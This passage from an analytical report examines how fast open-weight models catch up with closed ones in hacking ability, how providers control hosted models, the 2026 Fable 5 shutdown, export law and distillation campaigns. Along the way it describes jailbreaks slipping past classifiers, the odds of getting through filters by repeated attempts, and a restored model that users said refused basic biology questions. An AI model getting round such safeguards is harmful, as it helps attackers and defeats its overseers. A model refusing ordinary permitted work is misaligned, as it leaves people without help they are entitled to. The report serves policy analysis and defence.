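| One 100-million-token network attack | $46 | $85 | $1.19 | $85 |
| One narrow task | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The costs per task compare GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts. Even so, someone willing to use the hacking ability of half a year ago can get it for less, and for far less with V4-Pro.

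AISI listed several weaknesses in its evidence. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It gave less weight to the network attacks because it had only a few simulated networks, and it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warned against assuming that open models would repeat the big jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

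### Kimi K3 and the limits of a general index

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash up to being able to run any code on the target machine.

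| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to the last stage | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) presented this as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. But K3's one complete attack is still significant, because the two institutes concluded that the model could break into small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access.

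By Raschka's measure, K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out, yet it scored less than half as much as the leading models on ExploitBench. One reason is that a general index is an average, so strong coding and mathematics can hide weak hacking.

Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability, so two models that score almost equally on short questions can differ widely in how often they complete a long attack. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability p^32. That is 72% when p is 99%, 19% when p is 95%, and 3% when p is 90%. These figures are only illustrations, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them.

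Developers also work hardest on the tests they advertise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that K3 scored exceptionally well on the tests the big companies report, but was brittle in a way that made him suspect it had been tuned to benchmarks. The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain the gap, because imitating a rival's answers may not transfer all its abilities.

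A developer can deliberately weaken a model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). So that model's 64-day lag on a general index is a poor guide to how far behind it is at hacking.

The lag for a dangerous ability can be longer or shorter than the lag for overall ability. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Someone therefore has to test for a dangerous ability, because its lag can't be worked out by adding a fixed number of months to the general lag.

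For misuse, the K3 comparison exaggerates the difference in one respect. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get versions with safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, so its lower score is closer to what an attacker could use than the American models' scores are.

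### GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap

The K3 result was out of date within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). That is more than double GLM-5.2's score but still well below the 76.2% that the leading American models averaged in July.

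There is now at least a partial answer to the question AISI had left open, whether open models would repeat April's jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open ones look dangerous, so independent tests matter. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

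In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on real software. Mozilla often publishes the code of a security fix for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. By working backwards from such fixes, GLM-5.3 produced successful attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of computing per release. An ability like this makes the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it much more dangerous.

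Epoch AI also has a version of its index for hacking alone. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is between GPT-5.4, from March, which scored 157, and two models from April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which scored 162 and 165. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Epoch AI describes GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind, but warns that some scores rest on only a few tests.

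Epoch AI's figure is longer than AISI's figure for GLM-5.2 mostly because Epoch AI counted back from October, while Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. By the D − T rule, GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind at release. That is within AISI's range, so the two findings are compatible.

Those months can help defenders who have access to the closed models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected security teams first, and Fasano and colleagues say the teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair, so defenders have less time than the full lag.

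### What makes the lag look too short or too long

These comparisons understate the lag because they measure it from public release, although developers finish and test models before then and keep some for internal use. Raschka, Edwards and Emberson all acknowledge this. If a company has an ability internally for three months before release, and an open model matches it four months after release, the real technical lag is seven months. A government asking how far ahead its companies are should count from the internal date, but a criminal who could never use the internal version is affected only by when a usable one appears.

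Weak elicitation makes the lag look longer than it is. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, through good prompts, the right tools, enough time, or a little further training. Developers of closed models usually do this before release. An outside tester may run a new open-weight model in a standard setup, whereas a capable attacker could spend weeks improving its performance. AISI thought weak elicitation made only a slight difference in its own tests. The effect could be larger for long tasks that depend heavily on the software around the model.

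Old benchmarks can also mislead, because once the leading models score near the maximum on a test, an open model that has only caught up on last year's skills looks almost level with them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, tried to avoid this by dividing the history of language models into three eras and choosing separate tests for each. In the first era, up to 2024, developers mainly made models larger; in the second, models learned to reason at length; and in the third, they work as agents. For the first era, they used tests of school mathematics, short programming problems and factual questions. They ran most of the tests themselves, serving each open model with software and hardware from the time of its release.

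They found that the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up. In each cycle, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that started it. That trend is based on only three cycles, and so two halvings, and the choice of tests and starting models depended partly on judgment. The time taken to match that first model is also a narrower measure than the usual lag, because closed developers keep improving while others catch up. The cycles help explain how Epoch AI could see the general lag widen slightly between two measurements while AISI saw the hacking lag narrow.

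The lag also depends on what a test covers. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, compared with four on the general index. Mantell and Stewart report that, among 11 tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, open models struggled even with well-defined ones such as coding and data analysis.

The evidence supports a range better than a single number. I would estimate that an open model is publicly released three to seven months after a closed model with similar ability, and that the gap is somewhat longer for demanding work that developers don't advertise. A new kind of ability could take longer still if the method behind it stayed secret.

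### From a data centre to one graphics card

The models that set these records need hardware that few individuals own. Kimi K3's download is nearly fifty times as large as the 32 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming graphics card. One such card can hold a model of at most about 60 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, with little room left for working memory.

So there is a second lag before a much smaller model reaches the same level. Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is the total lag between the best closed models and ones that run on a home computer. Epoch AI measured a three-month lag for open models around the same time, so the step from data-centre hardware to one card accounts for roughly three to nine months.

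The estimate dates from August 2025 and is still the latest that Epoch AI lists. It comes from general tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, and Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer. Such a model could plausibly fail at long attacks. Smaller models also trailed in Mozilla's figures for September 2026. On Artificial Analysis's general index, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics card scored 23 points below.

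The $32,000 desktop cluster from the previous section can run GLM-5.3, the strongest open model for hacking in August 2026, so anyone who can afford the cluster can shorten the wait. A small criminal group could have run the model in an ordinary office as soon as Z.ai published it.

### How widely people use open-weight models

Open-weight models already have a large share of some markets. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from developers to many providers, were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's figures exaggerate the overall share of open models, because it mostly attracts developers who compare models and prices, and its data leave out everyone who goes directly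 to ChatGPT or a similar service.

Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues point out that this is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The figures are months apart in a fast-growing market, and the OpenAI figure doesn't include ChatGPT.

In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to be used in a finished product or service. High infrastructure costs were an obstacle for 27% of developers, while only 17% said the models did not perform well enough.

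The OpenRouter and Fireworks figures count only hosted use, not the copies people run on their own machines. Users who want to hide what they are doing would be most likely to run a model that way.

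## What can be controlled while a model stays on its developer's servers?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse customers, block individual requests, watch accounts for misuse, give a few trusted users access first, and switch the model off. It can tighten any of these controls within hours. But it often doesn't know who is using the model, which is why the US order of June 2026 against foreign users led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for everyone.

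### Who is the customer?

An identity check ties an account to a person or company through a phone number, a payment card or an official document. It mostly stops casual and anonymous users. It also makes bans harder to evade, because a banned user needs a new identity as well as a new email address. Organised criminals can still pass the check with other people's identities, and attackers have used resold accounts, which a later section covers. The check also delays honest users and reduces their privacy, and people without the right documents may lose access.

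Even a verified account doesn't necessarily show the holder's nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Business accounts make this harder, because the provider deals with the company and may never learn which employee typed a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that staff may also reach a model indirectly, through a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent that calls it. Some of these tools switch to the newest model automatically. To enforce a nationality rule, each business customer would have to work out which employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the model by any of these routes.

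Regional blocks rely on cruder information, usually the network address of a request and the country of the payment card. They barely inconvenience users in permitted countries, and they stop people in blocked countries who don't try to hide their location. A VPN, which relays traffic through another country, gets around the address check. Regional blocks also can't replace nationality checks, since a block on Russia lets through a Russian citizen living in Ohio and stops an American visiting Moscow.

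A vetted customer in a friendly country can still worry a government. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), American officials thought Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The concern reportedly involved a South Korean telecommunications company.

### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is usually a smaller AI model, called a classifier, that checks what the user asks and what the main model produces, and blocks anything it rates as dangerous. It works equally well on anonymous and verified users. But it can't determine a user's intent, because a request to find the security holes in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

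Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably benign, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who slightly fools the classifiers will then usually get help only with requests in that margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so the classifiers block a lot of harmless work.

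The safety margin is meant to limit the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak gets an answer from within the margin. A narrow harmful one unlocks a single dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June, though the company had already said that someone probably would eventually.

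Attackers are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. In a hypothetical day, users send a million coding requests, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others will block 99 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. To reduce the effect of these mistakes, Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer when the classifiers block a request to Fable 5. Legitimate users then get a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal, and attackers get only the help of a model that was already on sale.

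That arrangement makes sense only while Fable 5 can do things that other available models can't. An open-weight model usually matches its hacking ability within months, and after that the filter mostly inconveniences honest customers.

### Watching accounts over time

Classifiers evaluate a conversation as it happens. Staff can also monitor accounts for patterns that don't show in any single request, such as a customer rewording the same blocked question a hundred times.

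Filters are imperfect, so an attacker may get through by trying repeatedly. If a filter stops a given trick 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A provider that suspends the account after ten blocked attempts cuts that chance to under 10%. The attacker then needs more accounts, which identity checks make harder to get. Real attempts are not independent, however, and one success may be worth little.

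Monitoring requires the provider to keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy caused real difficulties with customers. A law firm or hospital may have promised its own clients that no outside company would store their information.

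Monitoring works best against long campaigns that need many requests. Someone who needs only one answer may get it before any reviewer looks at the account. Providers also watch for customers who collect answers in bulk to train a rival model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which raises separate problems. Later sections cover both topics.

### Releasing a model to a few users first

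In a staged release, the developer chooses the first users and adds others later. Anthropic did this with its models most capable of hacking, starting with Claude Mythos Preview. It gave that model only to selected partners in April 2026. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was available to anyone.

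OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in stages, partly because the government asked it to limit the model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A short list of government-approved partners got access on 26 June, and a wider release followed in July. OpenAI said the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

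Staged release is the only one of these controls that puts defenders ahead of attackers. But it shuts out almost everyone else, including small companies that defend their own networks and have no contacts at a leading AI developer. The vetting also has to cover anyone the chosen organisations give access to, as the dispute over the South Korean partner showed.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

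Withdrawal needs no information about the user at all. The provider stops serving the model, and every customer loses it at once.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when this happened. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested the model with the government before release and received approval to deploy it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting, and the government learned of their report.

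What followed is disputed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

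At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including those it employed, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report of the letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but didn't explain what they would use them for. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for all its customers, though its older models stayed available.

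The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. By 30 June, the company had acknowledged that Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the results are right, foreign users cut off by the order could still get what this jailbreak provided from other models. Officials may have worried more about what the next jailbreak would unlock.

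News reports differ on whether the shutdown lasted two weeks, two and a half weeks or three weeks, partly because the models came back at different times. The sequence of events is clearer in Anthropic's announcements and Lutnick's letters.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
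| 26 June | Still off | Licence requirement dropped for more than 100 listed US organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back, with access for the wider group of partners still under discussion on 30 June |

Anthropic had to add a new classifier to restore the model. It worked with the government to train the classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks.

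According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's own, more specific list includes giving the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and providing staff and computing power for the tests.

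Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks, which might have shortened the argument in June. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

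On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two.

### Does an answer export the model?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can send one to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

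The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a fixed set of countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to foreign nationals of every country. Lutnick also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

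The rule applies clearly to weights, because an Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights of Fable 5 has access to the technology itself. An ordinary customer never receives the weights and sees only the text the model produces. The legal dispute is mainly about whether sending that text "releases" the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving customers access to a hosted model probably doesn't count as a release of technology under the export rules. In 2016, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay's best comparison is with ordinary software, which programmers write as readable source code and a tool then converts into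 object code that computers run. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. On this reasoning, access to a model shouldn't become a release just because customers can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct its abilities by collecting its answers, though the Commerce Department might argue that it does.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein points out that the House thought such a law necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered software that customers use over the internet.

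Rozenshtein also gives a better argument for the government, based on the model's answers. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user working instructions for such a tool, the user has plainly received something, whether or not anyone has released the model. The government could then defend a complete ban as a precaution, because if the filters can't reliably block these answers, the only sure way to prevent them is to end all foreign access.

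Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the practical case for officials to stop a possible export first and settle the technical argument afterwards. A company can recover from a few weeks offline, but nobody can take back an attack method once a hostile government has it.

The government's argument has two problems. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models, not for particular kinds of answer, and the answers it was meant to prevent did not exist yet. The precaution also depends on the filters being inadequate, which Anthropic denied and the government never showed in public. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI, who examined the safeguards before and after the change, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The argument would work better for an order that covered specific dangerous outputs. It looks weak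 as a basis for cutting off every foreign user, including those with harmless requests such as help with a spreadsheet.

Other laws would not clearly have worked better. The Commerce Department could have put the models on its standing list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the entry for model weights. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, but the law that grants them exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

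On 18 June, four House members from both parties raised some of these problems in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick what evidence supported the order, whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

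Five days later, Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech sued the US government. The San Jose company builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's arguments that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Anthropic did not join the case. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and no court appears to have decided whether a model's answer is an export.

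### The power is still there

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, because an "is informed" letter doesn't go through the same process as a licence application (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

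Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which trusted partners should get it first. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not. Developers who decline therefore risk restrictions under a legal power that no court has tested.

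Some members of Congress want to write a shutdown power into law. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by July, would require companies to build a way to shut down their AI systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the bill. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, had signed the letter questioning the June order. The bill addresses AI systems that escape their operators' control, whereas the June order was about who could use a working product. In November, BIS extended its rules on remote access to advanced chips and servers, which a later section covers.

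### Did users move to models they could run themselves?

The shutdown gave customers a reason to want a model that nobody could switch off. It interrupted the work of some customers who had nothing to do with the government's concern. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

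The shutdown gave suppliers of other models a chance to promote them. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any business could download and use regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats all three announcements as responses to the shutdown. The shutdown could plausibly have prompted the advertising, but not the models themselves, since nobody could train and prepare a model like GLM-5.2 in a day.

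Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before June, and low prices are an obvious reason for it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that Chinese competitors were gaining ground during the confusion.

This evidence shows rival suppliers using the shutdown in their marketing and foreign governments resenting it, but it doesn't measure how many customers left Anthropic because of the order. A business can also prepare for the next shutdown without leaving, by continuing to pay for Fable 5 while keeping an open-weight model ready on its own servers. Such backups would barely show in market figures, but they would weaken the next order because some of the people it was meant to cut off would already have a replacement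 running.

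## Can a model be copied through its answers?

A rival that has saved enough of a hosted model's answers can use them to train its own model, even after the original is switched off. This is distillation without the provider's permission. The rival's model gains some of the original's skills, usually without its safeguards, but is never an exact copy. The rival also still needs a capable model to start from and a lot of further training. Providers can make collecting answers slower and more expensive, but they have no good way to stop it completely.

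### From probabilities to plain text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to fit the skill of a large, slow model (the teacher) into a small, fast one (the student). An ordinary training example gives only the right answer, such as "this picture shows a 2", while a trained teacher also gives probabilities for other answers. If it gives "2" a probability of 90% and "3" a probability of 7%, the student learns that this particular 2 looks a little like a 3.

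With T(x) and S(x) again standing for the teacher's and the student's probabilities, training reduces this sum over all possible answers x:

loss = −Σ T(x) × log S(x)

Like DeepSeek's formula for merging its specialists, this loss is lowest when the two models' probabilities match. But when the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the other answers barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided both models' raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a teacher's raw scores for three answers are 10, 6 and 4. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 4, they are 63%, 23% and 14%, so the student can learn from all three. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned from a larger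 network, which made 67.

This method needs the teacher's probability for every possible answer, but a hosted model's customers usually receive only text. They can still train a student to predict each token w that the teacher wrote, with a loss of −log S(w). Because the teacher samples w from its own probabilities, the average loss over many samples approaches the sum in the formula above. The text is a noisy version of the same information, and a distiller compensates by collecting more of it. Because this is ordinary next-token training, the student doesn't need the same design or vocabulary as the teacher.

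Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build the open Olmo models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for distillation. The training examples have become much longer as models have learned to reason. Lambert's RLHF Book lecture, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, compares well-known public datasets. Stanford's Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a later dataset for teaching reasoning, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

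To train a student model to work as an agent, a developer saves whole sessions of the teacher model's work: the instruction, the teacher's reasoning, the command it ran, the result, and what it did next. The developer then trains the student to predict the teacher's part. The developer can also use the teacher to write the tasks or to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

### What the American companies reported

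Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

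OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had used other companies' routing services to disguise their access. Google described attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Google didn't explicitly name anyone.

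Anthropic's later counts are much higher. In June, the company told US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the total at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) then raised the figure for Alibaba to 151 million exchanges over a longer period and named more companies.

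| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |

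The September report also describes distillers getting Claude's answers without writing the prompts themselves. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person and so unknowingly sent it to an American company. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded.

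Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported tighter export controls on them. But the American government has since made similar accusations, and OpenAI's account of DeepSeek is consistent with them.

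In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. His argument defends the technique but doesn't answer the charge about false accounts. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the article was published. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American position as an effort to keep both access to frontier AI and the competition around it in line with American interests.

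### The accusation about Kimi K3

The dispute became more heated after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On 21 July, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without detection (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026). In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation, saying Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

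The timing makes it unlikely that this mattered much. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Data collected from it would have come too late for K3's pre-training, but possibly in time for a last round of fine-tuning. In a later note, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. Moonshot may still have collected the data, as the advisory says, but it would have been more useful for K3.1 Pro in October.

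Some Chinese models say they are Claude when a user asks, but these "watermarks" are ambiguous too. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict Claude's text also picks up phrases that often appear in it. Such an answer suggests that Claude's text was in the training data, but it doesn't show how much there was or how much it improved the model.

The advisory's timeline also has a problem. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but it couldn't have used it to train R1.

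### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

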